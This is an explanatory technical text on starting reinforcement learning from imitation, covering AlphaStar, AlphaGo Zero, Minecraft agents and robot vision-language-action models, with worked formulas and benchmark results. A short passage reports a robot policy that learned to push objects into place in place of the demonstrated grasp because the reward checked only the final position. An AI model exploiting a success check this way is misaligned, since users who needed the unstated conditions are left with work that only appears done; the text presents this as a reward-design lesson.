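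DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), says that learning human strategies and continuing to explore them during self-play were key to the agent's performance. It says that without prior knowledge, even a strong self-play system would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies.

### A league of opponents

In ordinary self-play, an agent can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and forget how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind therefore trained 12 agents together in a league and regularly added frozen copies of them as opponents. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

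The three main agents, one per race, played 35% of their games as self-play and most of the rest against frozen players, with a preference for those they struggled to beat. An opponent $B$ came up with a probability proportional to

$$\left(1-P(\text{agent beats } B)\right)^p.$$

With $p=2$, for example, an agent that beats one opponent in 50% of games and another in 90% would play the first 25 times as often as the second.

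The other nine agents were exploiters, trained to expose weaknesses. Three main exploiters trained against the main agents, and six league exploiters trained against the whole league. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system stored a copy and reset the exploiter to the clone's weights. League exploiters had a 25% chance of being reset when a copy was stored, and the main agents were never reset. A reset returned an exploiter to the full range of human strategies, from which it could search for a new weakness.

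### What 44 days of training added

DeepMind tested the agents on the game's official server under anonymous accounts. The agents saw the map through a camera view like a human player's and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

| Race | Clone's rating | Rating after 44 days | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 |

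The final agents ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Each final rating is based on 30 games, so its standard error is roughly 130 to 160 points under the game's rating model. This error makes the ranking of the races uncertain, but it is small compared with the gains of more than 2,000 points.

Only the Protoss agent ended with a rating above 6,200, the lowest among the players whose games were used in the last stage of cloning. The league therefore brought AlphaStar roughly to the level of its best demonstrators. Such a gain could come largely from practice in situations the policy itself reached.

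Faster play explains little of the agents' final strength. They averaged between 183 and 211 effective actions per minute, slightly more than their human opponents, but the agents' peaks were much lower. In a smaller experiment, halving the limit on actions lowered the rating by only 4 Elo points, while removing the limit lowered it by 148. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents without a limit spend their training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies.

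The evidence that AlphaStar developed new strategies is mixed. In DeepMind's announcement, the professional player Diego Schwimer credits it with "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". But *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) counted the units in AlphaStar's published games and found that its Zerg agent used only four types of unit in all its games against other Zerg players.

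### What each use of human data contributed

To measure the value of the human data, Vinyals and colleagues trained several versions of the agent in a reduced setup and rated each over 11,000 games. The ratings below come from the labels in the published figure. They use a different scale from the server ratings, on which a program that never acts is rated zero.

| Version | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Expected win rate against the row above |
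|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 149 | | |
| Clone, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 787 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning started from the clone | 1,020 | 84 | 62% |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 | 90% |
| The same, with the strategy summary $z$ | 1,540 | 140 | 69% |

The win rates use the standard Elo formula, with powers of 10. The paper prints it with powers of $e$, which would turn the 380-point gain into a win rate of 72% instead of 90%, but the paper's other results fit powers of 10 better. For example, the clone rates 333 points above the elite built-in opponent, which means a win rate of 87% with powers of 10 and 70% with powers of $e$. The measured win rates for Protoss clones against that opponent were 87% before the final stage of cloning and 96% after it.

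Without human data, reinforcement learning produced an agent rated well below the "very easy" built-in opponent, which was rated 418. An agent that started from the clone's weights improved on the clone by only 84 points. Adding the KL penalty and $z$ raised the improvement to 604 points. About 86% of that improvement therefore depended on using human data throughout training, not just at the start.

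So the penalty and $z$, as well as the outcome signal, contributed to the 604 points. They contain no information about who won, but they kept the policy trying strategies that the outcome signal could then improve.

The experiment has several limits:

- It covered one map and only Protoss against Protoss, with no exploiters.
- Training stopped at $10^{10}$ steps, about 5% of the length of the full run. Reinforcement learning without the penalty, or without any human data, might have caught up later.
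- The test opponents themselves came from training that used human data, which may favor agents that stay close to human strategies.
- The team added the parts in only one order, so the 140 points for $z$ are its value on top of the penalty. On its own, $z$ might have added more or less.

The gap between 149 and 936 is so large that these limits are unlikely to reverse it. The split between the penalty and $z$ is less certain.

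### How robust was the final agent?

In the reduced setup, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

DeepMind also trained 17 held-out opponents, each on one hand-picked strategy. One strategy was the cannon rush, in which a player builds armed towers beside the enemy base in the opening minutes. Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a growing share of these opponents. (The published graph's caption says the reverse, but the graph's axis and the main text support this reading.) The main exploiters also became less successful, and Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

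Another possible explanation for the exploiters' decline is that, late in training, they had too little time to become good. A main exploiter was reset to the clone after at most $4\times10^9$ steps, or about 22 hours, while the main agents kept everything they had learned.

Huang, Wu and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They rebuilt AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale, and its exploiters also faded. They then built a second league, ROA-Star, in which many exploiters pursued a specific strategy and some started from the main agent's current weights. Those exploiters remained competitive. After ten days, the main agent from the rebuilt AlphaStar league still had serious weaknesses, even though its own exploiters had faded. It won 70% of its games on average against the players of both leagues,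 but only 1% against its toughest opponent.

The games against people also did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. Its opponents did not know they were playing it, and DeepMind stopped the midpoint test early after the agent's anonymity was compromised. Someone who could play it twenty times in a row and study the recordings might have found a reliable way to win.

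AlphaStar seems to have had such weaknesses. Huang and colleagues report that in the published games, Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. DeepMind had included a cannon rush among its held-out opponents, so a trained agent's version of a strategy may be a poor substitute for a person's. Dave Churchill, one of the paper's reviewers, also thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before (Garisto, 2019).

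Huang and colleagues ran the missing test on ROA-Star, not AlphaStar. Three professionals each played it 20 times, with breaks to study the recordings, and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star led at first, but its win rate fell as the players learned more about it, a decline that a rating from single games against strangers would not have shown. It finished with scores of 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10.

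### What later agents confirmed and revised

Later teams showed that the two-stage method works with much less computing power. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes an agent trained in about ten days on a single PC with one graphics processor. Reinforcement learning still made the agent significantly better than the version trained only by imitation, though only against built-in opponents on one map.

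The clone may also need far fewer games than AlphaStar's did. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, trained clones on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 recordings, and all three peaked at slightly above 70% wins against the elite built-in opponent. Training on about 17,000 games chosen from better players raised the peak to around 85%, and larger training batches and a final stage on 3,458 wins by strong players brought it to 97%. Han and colleagues raised their clone's win rate from 68% to 85% by giving less weight to waiting and more to rare commands.

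SCC's reinforcement learning used only Terran against Terran on one map, but the gains carried over to other conditions. On a map not used in any of SCC's training, the clone won 8% of games against a cheating built-in Protoss opponent, while the final agent won 100%. This suggests that training on outcomes improved general skills, not only responses to familiar opponents.

SCC also beat two professional champions 2–0 each. In one match it relied on large numbers of landed Vikings, a strategy people rarely use, though some players later adopted it. So an agent trained with a KL penalty and rewards for following human strategies could still find an unusual one. However, some of its improvement may have come from speed, because its average rate rose from 250 to about 400 actions per minute during training.

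Both teams revised AlphaStar's practice of resetting exploiters to the clone. Wang and colleagues found that exploiters starting from the clone took longer and longer to train as the league grew stronger, so they started new ones from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a particular human strategy. Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's league, with games arriving at about 1/73 of the original rate. Within days, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks despite having the KL penalty and $z$, so the penalty alone does not guarantee variety. They made the league more varied by starting some exploiters from clones of specific strategies and letting exploiters continue from earlier versions.

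Han and colleagues also found that the KL penalty can hold an agent back when the clone is weak. Their clone lost games to players in the Platinum league, whereas AlphaStar's had reached Diamond, the league above. For the last 15 days of a 57-day run, they added a second penalty that, during the first four minutes of each game, kept the main agent close to a copy of itself from about 12 hours earlier. Because this copy improved along with the agent, the penalty limited sudden changes without keeping the agent close to poor play, and the agent improved much faster. The final agent beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1.

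## Deciding how much imitation to do first

Without human games, AlphaStar's reinforcement learning produced an agent weaker than StarCraft II's "very easy" opponent. But Go programs now become superhuman from the rules alone. Whether a new task needs demonstrations depends mostly on how often an untrained policy succeeds and how easily it can try again.

### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random weights and learned only by playing against itself. Unlike the first AlphaGo, it used search during training as well as in matches. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search guided by its current network. The network then learned to predict the winner $z$ and the search's move probabilities $\pi$, which reflect how often the search tried each move:

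$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $v$ is the network's predicted result, $p$ is its move probabilities, and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is the cloning loss with the search's choices in place of a human's. Search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so copying those moves strengthens the network, which improves the next search. Every move supplies a training target, whereas REINFORCE learns only from the result of the game.

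For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture on human Go games. This network predicted 60.4% of the human moves in its test set and was the stronger player at first. It also remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of their games. But the self-taught player overcame the head start from imitation and beat it within 24 hours.

The experiment compares imitation alone with reinforcement learning alone. It does not test whether reinforcement learning would have been faster or produced a stronger player if it had started from a network trained on human games. The closest evidence comes from AlphaGo Master, which trained on human games and then by reinforcement learning. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for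 Master and 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Zero also won 89 of 100 games against Master.

Master and Zero had the same architecture, learning algorithm and search method, but only Master started from human data, used handcrafted input features and ran playouts. Any of these three differences could account for part of the 327-point gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting from human data.

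The comparison with the version that beat Lee Sedol is even harder to interpret, because better network design could explain much of Zero's 1,446-point lead. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same self-play games, a more modern type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, nevertheless credit the program's power mainly to the new algorithm.

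Outcome feedback led to strategies absent from the human games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later chose previously unknown variants over them. It also learned ladders late in training, although human beginners learn these capturing sequences early.

Go suits learning without imitation because every self-play game has a winner, so even two random players generate useful feedback from the start. The rules also provide a perfect simulator that scores each game automatically, and many games can run in parallel. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. At 0.4 seconds per move and 150 to 200 moves per game, playing them one after another would have taken 9 to 12 years.

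### Minecraft, where random play earns almost nothing

Minecraft is an open-ended video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Making a diamond pickaxe requires a long chain of steps, from chopping wood to smelting iron and mining diamonds. It usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Even the first step, collecting one log, is hard to find by chance because it takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that randomly attacks half the time has a chance of $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in $10^{18}$, of doing that from any given moment.

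Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used online videos to get past this. Such videos show what happened on screen but not which keys the player pressed. The team at OpenAI worked in four steps:

1. They recorded contractors' screens, key presses and mouse movements, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to infer each action from the frames before and after it. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
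2. This network labeled about 70,000 hours of online video with actions.
3. A clone with 500 million parameters trained on the labeled videos for about nine days on 720 GPUs.
4. A smaller clone, with 248 million parameters, continued with reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute games. It earned a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The first step works because inferring an action from its visible effects is much easier than predicting what a person will do next. The large clone was a poor player. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. As a starting point for reinforcement learning, though, cloning made an enormous difference:

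| Starting point | Total reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves |
| Clone of all the videos | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Clone trained further on early-game videos | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| The same early-game clone, without a KL penalty | Low | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

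The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for contractors given the same goal and ten minutes. But the contractors made a diamond pickaxe in 12% of games, or about four of every five in which they found diamonds. The agent made one in about an eighth of the games in which it found diamonds. Reinforcement learning had turned skills scattered across the human videos into a fairly reliable sequence, except for making the diamond pickaxe at the end.

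As in AlphaStar, much of the gain depended on a KL penalty that kept the agent close to the clone. Baker and colleagues think that without this penalty, the agent lost later skills, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe, while it was still learning to chop wood and before those skills could earn any reward.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. But it had an easier interface that let it craft an item with a single action, while VPT had to drag items around a menu with the mouse. Simplifying the actions is therefore an alternative to collecting demonstrations, where the task allows it.

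Its successor, Dreamer 4, uses the mouse and keyboard but never practices in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a network on recordings of human play to predict how the game responds to actions. They cloned the players' behavior and then ran reinforcement learning inside this simulation, with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone. The network also predicted the rewards, which it had learned to do from events in the recordings.

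| Agent | Human play | Practice in the game | Crafting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | None | 1,400 hours | One action per item | Collects diamonds |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | About 2,000 labeled hours and 70,000 hours of video | 194,000 hours | Mouse and menus | Diamonds in almost 20% of 10-minute games |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 labeled hours | None | Mouse and menus | Diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute games |

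Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for a cloned vision-language-action model. The two agents started from different networks, so reinforcement learning does not explain the whole gap. A better baseline is the version of Dreamer 4 trained only by imitation. Hafner and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made this version more reliable and faster, with the largest improvements at the hardest milestones.

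Other recent game agents begin with imitation. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to many Minecraft tasks after large-scale pretraining. *Player-1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in synthetic environments after supervised training, and reports gains outside those environments.

The demonstrations don't have to come from people, either. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), software generates new games, and scripted experts play them to produce the training data. The resulting agent uses no newly collected human play and no reinforcement learning on the target game. Where such scripts are possible, collecting demonstrations takes much less effort.

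### The arithmetic of rare success

If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A clone that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, compared with 0.8% for a clone that succeeds 0.1% of the time.

Groups of about this size matter because many current methods compare several attempts at the same task. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the advantage of attempt $i$ is

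$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group's rewards. With one success in eight, the success gets an advantage of about $+2.6$ and each failure about $-0.4$. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. The same happens if all eight succeed, so a policy that almost never fails also learns slowly.

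More attempts can make up for a low success rate, but they take time. The first success takes 10 attempts on average at a rate of 10%, and 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. On a robot that needs a minute per attempt, that means ten minutes in the first case and about 17 hours in the second. Even after 1,000 attempts, the clone with the 0.1% rate has a 37% chance of never having succeeded.

Rewarding intermediate steps helps because the agent reaches them more often than the final goal, but it must still complete each step often enough to learn from the reward. The first VPT clone learned to make furnaces during reinforcement learning and then got stuck. Baker and colleagues suggest that it was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. Further cloning on early-game videos before reinforcement learning got the agent past that point.

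A team can run the clone before deciding whether it needs more demonstrations. Even if the clone fails all of 50 attempts, its true success rate could be almost 6%, which would be high enough for reinforcement learning to begin. The team should also check each task separately, because an average of 50% could mean that the clone always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the rest.

### Why a more accurate clone can be harder to improve

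Two clones with the same success rate can respond very differently to reinforcement learning. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, explain this through coverage, meaning whether the clone sometimes tries every action the demonstrator might take. A clone $\pi$ covers the demonstrator $\pi^*$ with parameter $\gamma$ if, in every situation and for every action,

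$$\pi(a\mid s) \ge \gamma\,\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, the clone may need ten times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce a particular action.

Plain cloning can fail this condition completely. If a demonstrator uses a certain grasp 10% of the time and the recordings contain ten examples of the situation, there is a 35% chance that none of them shows that grasp. A clone that matches the recorded frequencies exactly will then never try it, so no number of rollouts will show that it works. Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has much the same effect.

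Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, this happens at least half the time when there are too few demonstrations. When it does, the clone cannot match the demonstrator, no matter how long reinforcement learning continues on the clone's own rollouts.

Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere restores some coverage, but it also disturbs actions that the clone already performs well. Their method, posterior behavioral cloning, adds variety only where the demonstrations leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. In the simplest case, with $N(s)$ recordings of a situation and $K$ possible actions, it draws on the estimate

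$$\frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+K}.$$

If there are four possible actions and all three recordings show the same one, plain cloning gives that action a probability of 100%. The formula gives it 57% and each of the others 14%. With 300 recordings of the same action, the formula gives it 99%. The full method mixes this estimate with the plain clone, so it adds less randomness than these figures suggest.

For robots, which have continuous actions, the team trained many networks, each on a random resample of the demonstrations, and measured how much their predictions differed. The team then trained the clone on the recorded actions plus random noise, with more noise where the predictions differed more.

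The experiments covered 16 simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO, a robot manipulation benchmark. After cloning, the policy's weights stayed fixed, and 2,000 rollouts per task were used to learn which actions led to success. In later attempts, the robot sampled several actions from the cloned policy at each step and carried out the one with the highest predicted value.

| Cloning method | Success of the clone | Success after learning from rollouts |
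|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Posterior | 23.5% | 63.4% |

The clones started within three points of one another and finished up to 27 points apart. A test on a real robot arm showed a difference in the same direction. With ten demonstrations and 100 practice rollouts, the plain clone improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 attempts at putting corn in a pot, and the posterior clone improved from 7 to 13. The samples are small, and the posterior clone was already ahead before practice.

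In one experiment, the benefit of the posterior clone came from having better actions to choose among after practice, rather than from better exploration during practice. On a simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one clone to collect the practice data and another to propose actions afterward. When the plain clone collected the data and the posterior clone proposed the actions, success was 82.7%, about the same as using the posterior clone for both (81.3%). With the roles reversed, success was only 29.4%. The result may not apply to methods that change the clone's weights, because the two roles cannot be separated in this way.

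VPT is another case in which a stronger clone was a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Further cloning on recordings of people building houses increased the number of crafting tables the agent made 213-fold and led it to make stone tools. Further cloning on early-game videos increased the number only 2.5-fold and added no new skills. Yet in preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning worked better from the early-game clone. This may be because the agent learned a narrower range of behavior from the house recordings, but Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

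### When reinforcement learning made a good clone worse

A policy trained by imitation can succeed often and still get worse under reinforcement learning. *In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with a vision-language-action model that already succeeded in 90.4% of attempts on LIBERO. The paper's system, VLA-Talker, uses separate perception tools to add short descriptions of where the gripper and objects are. The team trained the model to use these descriptions by imitation, by reinforcement learning, or by one after the other.

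| Training added to the original model | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 90.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 87.8% |
| Imitation with descriptions | 95.6% |
| Imitation with descriptions, then reinforcement learning | 97.4% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to reinforcement learning being unstable when rewards are sparse and the starting point is poor. A lack of successes cannot be the reason, because at a success rate of 90.4%, about 55% of groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures. More likely, the original model had never learned to use the descriptions, so reinforcement learning had to teach it to use a new kind of input through success and failure alone. Success fell by 6.5 points on the tasks that vary the objects but hardly changed on the longest tasks.

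The added imitation stage gave the model new information and taught it to use it, in addition to providing more practice at copying. Most of the total improvement came from this stage. Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate by 1.8 points, which removed about 40% of the remaining failures. It helped most on the longest tasks, where success rose from 90.4% to 93.6%.

Yang and colleagues also found that plain cloning improved with more data, averaging 50.6% with five demonstrations per task, 77.4% with 25 and 90.4% with 50. Five may be enough for many tasks if the goal is only to give reinforcement learning some successes to work with. SimpleVLA-RL, a method for training robot policies in simulation, has started from one demonstration per task.

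### Is human data a ceiling or a necessary start?

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They also object to rewards that people assign before an action's results are known, because an agent trained on them cannot discover strategies that those people undervalue. They want rewards measured in the environment, such as exam results or the strength of a material, and they expect data from agents' own experience to eventually dwarf human data.

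Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest when matching people remains the training target, but human data can also be just a starting point. The Go program Master started from human games and went far beyond human play. AlphaProof, a mathematics program that Silver and Sutton use as an example, started with about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that human data reduced the need for exploration, and that earlier successes in simulation did not carry over to open-ended problems in the real world.

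The reasons to start with human data are mainly practical. Hafner and colleagues note that it is often infeasible to let a partly trained robot practice, because someone has to keep it safe, reset the scene and provide rewards in real time. VPT's reinforcement learning used 194,000 hours of play, about 22 years, even after imitation had taught the agent the basics. A game can run in thousands of copies at once, but each additional robot costs money and needs supervision. For most robot tasks, it is therefore sensible to do some imitation first, even if a policy trained from scratch might eventually do better.

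Starting from human play could still limit how good a policy eventually becomes, if it steers the policy toward familiar strategies that are good but not the best. AlphaGo Zero's preference for new corner sequences makes this plausible, but Master's lower rating does not establish it. A direct test would be to run AlphaGo Zero's training twice, once from random weights and once from the supervised twin's weights, until both runs stopped improving. DeepMind had everything it needed for this experiment, but Silver and colleagues did not report running it.

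## Training robot policies on success in simulation

A physics simulator removes most of the practical obstacles to robot practice. It can reset every object instantly, run hundreds of copies at once, and check from its internal state whether an attempt succeeded. Since 2025, several groups have used simulators to improve vision-language-action (VLA) models trained by imitation, applying reinforcement learning much as AlphaGo did through self-play. Success rates in simulation have often risen from around 50% to above 95%. The same kind of training has also helped on real robots, but success rates there remain much lower.

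### How a VLA model is cloned

A VLA model usually starts as a vision-language model, a network already trained on large numbers of images and texts. A robotics team then trains it on demonstrations to output commands. A command for a robot arm typically consists of seven numbers. Six set how the gripper should move and turn, and one opens or closes it.

The simplest way to train such a model by cloning is to treat each number as a word. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) describes this recipe, which Google's RT-2 introduced and the open-source model OpenVLA adopted. The recipe divides the range of each number into bins, assigns a rarely used text token to each bin, and uses the usual cloning loss to train the network to predict the demonstrator's token. The probability of a whole command is the product of its seven token probabilities. If each is 90%, the command has a probability of about 48%.

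Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. It has four main suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary the layout, the objects and the goal, respectively, while the Long suite requires longer sequences of actions. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, and the usual test runs the policy from 50 starting scenes per task.

### One round of training

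A round of reinforcement learning has five steps:

1. The simulator sets up a starting scene and gives the policy an instruction.
2. The policy makes a group of attempts from that scene, sampling its actions at random so that the attempts differ.
3. The simulator scores each attempt 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it did not.
4. The training program converts the scores into advantages.
5. It updates the weights, and the new policy starts the next round.

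Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) measures each attempt's advantage $A_i$ against the rest of its group. With three successes in eight attempts, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each success therefore gets an advantage of about $+1.29$ and each failure about $-0.77$. The update maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right],\qquad r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

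$G$ is the number of attempts, $T_i$ is the length of attempt $i$, and $r$ is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the robot took it. The clipping limits how much one round can change the policy. For example, if a successful attempt included an action with a probability of 10% and $\epsilon=0.2$, raising that probability to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further does not. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

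Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the same clipped ratio but gets a separate advantage for each step from a value function:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less, and $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate depends on later steps. If the predicted chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when an object slips, $\delta$ at that step is about $-0.5$. PPO can therefore assign most of the penalty to that step, whereas GRPO gives every action in the failed attempt the same $-0.77$.

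*π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO and PPO on LIBERO using π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence. The cloned policy succeeded in 77.1% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 91.5% after GRPO and 97.9% after PPO. The gap between the two methods was largest on the Long suite, where the decisive action in a failed attempt is presumably hardest to find. GRPO reached 77.6% there and PPO 93.0%. But PPO has to learn a value function first, and in another simulator, ManiSkill, success initially dipped, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the value function's inaccurate early predictions.

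### One demonstration and a simulator

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA. The official OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers without the probabilities GRPO needs, so the team rebuilt it to output action tokens and retrained it by behavior cloning. For LIBERO, the model received one camera image and the instruction, and output eight commands at a time.

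The reward was 1 or 0 for the whole attempt. Three changes to GRPO made practice more varied and informative:

- **Mixed groups only.** The team discarded groups in which all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, and sampled more until every group had both outcomes.
- **A higher upper limit.** The ratio could rise to 1.28 instead of 1.2 before clipping, so rare actions could gain probability faster.
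- **More random actions.** The team sampled at a temperature of 1.6 instead of 1.0, which turns a 90–10 choice between two tokens into roughly 80–20.

In separate comparisons on LIBERO-Long, each change added about 10 to 15 percentage points.

The team also removed the KL penalty to save memory and leave room for new behavior. This is surprising because AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent VPT both lost most of their gains without one. The penalty may have been unnecessary here because the LIBERO clone could already complete many tasks, so reinforcement learning rewarded every stage of a task from the start of training, which it did not do for VPT.

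| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per task | 63.6% | 54.9% | 59.6% | 17.3% | 48.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 91.7% | 96.9% |
| 50 demonstrations per task | 91.6% | 95.3% | 90.6% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 99.1% |

One demonstration per task followed by practice beat 50 demonstrations without practice. With practice, the extra demonstrations added 2.2 points. Replacing demonstrations with practice makes sense only where a simulation of the task and an automatic check for success already exist.

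LIBERO now leaves little room for improvement. Chen and colleagues list 96.9% for π0.5 trained by imitation alone on the full data, and *VLAFlow* (2026) calls the benchmark nearly saturated. *VLAFlow* also reports how models trained only on standard LIBERO perform on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained by imitation scored 67.9%, and RIPT-VLA, which used reinforcement learning, scored 68.4%. This isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but it shows that practice in a fixed set of scenes doesn't necessarily make a policy robust to changes in them.

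SimpleVLA-RL also raised success from 38.3% to 68.8% across 12 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a harder benchmark that tests two-armed robots under random clutter, lighting and table heights.

### When the clone never succeeds

On five RoboTwin tasks, Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations before reinforcement learning:

| Demonstrations per task | Clone | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
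| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Without task demonstrations, the model never succeeded and so learned nothing. It learned almost as little when it started with a very low success rate. On a task of picking up two bottles, the 100-demonstration clone improved only from 1.2% to 4.3%, while the 1,000-demonstration clone improved from 29.7% to 68.3%. At a success rate of 1.2%, only about 9% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, compared with about 94% at 29.7%.

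However, the starting success rate does not fully determine the gain. With 100 demonstrations, the clone succeeded in 9.4% of attempts at moving a can to a pot and 10.1% of attempts at placing a phone on a stand. Reinforcement learning raised success on the can task to 51.6%, but on the phone task only to 18.8%. The phone task may need more precise movements, or the clone may rarely have tried movements that work.

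### Does practice help with other tasks?

Li and colleagues also trained the one-demonstration clone on nine of the ten tasks in a LIBERO suite and tested it on the tenth. Further imitation on 450 demonstrations and reinforcement learning both raised success on the nine tasks above 90%. But further imitation often reduced success on the tenth task to 0%, while reinforcement learning improved it, in one Spatial task from 43.3% to 71.8%.

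The tenth task was probably not entirely new, because the starting clone had apparently trained on one demonstration of it. In a stricter test, Chen and colleagues trained on 45 tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and tested on five others, where performance fluctuated without clear improvement. The experiments suggest that practice strengthens related skills and damages existing skills less than further imitation does. They also suggest that practice does not teach the policy to pursue new kinds of goals.

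### A push instead of a grasp

In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, lifted it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy sometimes pushed the can into place instead. It also learned to push in other tasks that required placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behavior "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut.

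Pushing earned the same reward as grasping and avoided the risk of a failed grip. Copying the task demonstrations alone would not have favored pushing, so the outcome signal changed the policy's strategy as well as its execution. The movement itself may not have been new to the network, because OpenVLA had earlier trained on many other robot recordings, some of which may have shown pushing. Li and colleagues do not report how often the policy pushed, so readers cannot tell how much pushing contributed to its higher success rate.

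The shortcut is an improvement only if the can's final position is all that matters to the user. Someone who wants the can lifted over an obstacle, or an open can kept upright, needs a success check that includes those conditions. For a similar reason, Chen and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 in ManiSkill for grasping the object, partly to discourage the policy from throwing it.

### Shorter attempts and extra rewards

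In *VLA-RL*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train the original OpenVLA, raising its average success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 81.0%. A second network, trained to recognize progress, provided additional rewards during each attempt. They produced its training labels automatically by splitting successful attempts wherever the gripper opened or closed and giving positive labels to the actions leading up to moments when the arm nearly stopped.

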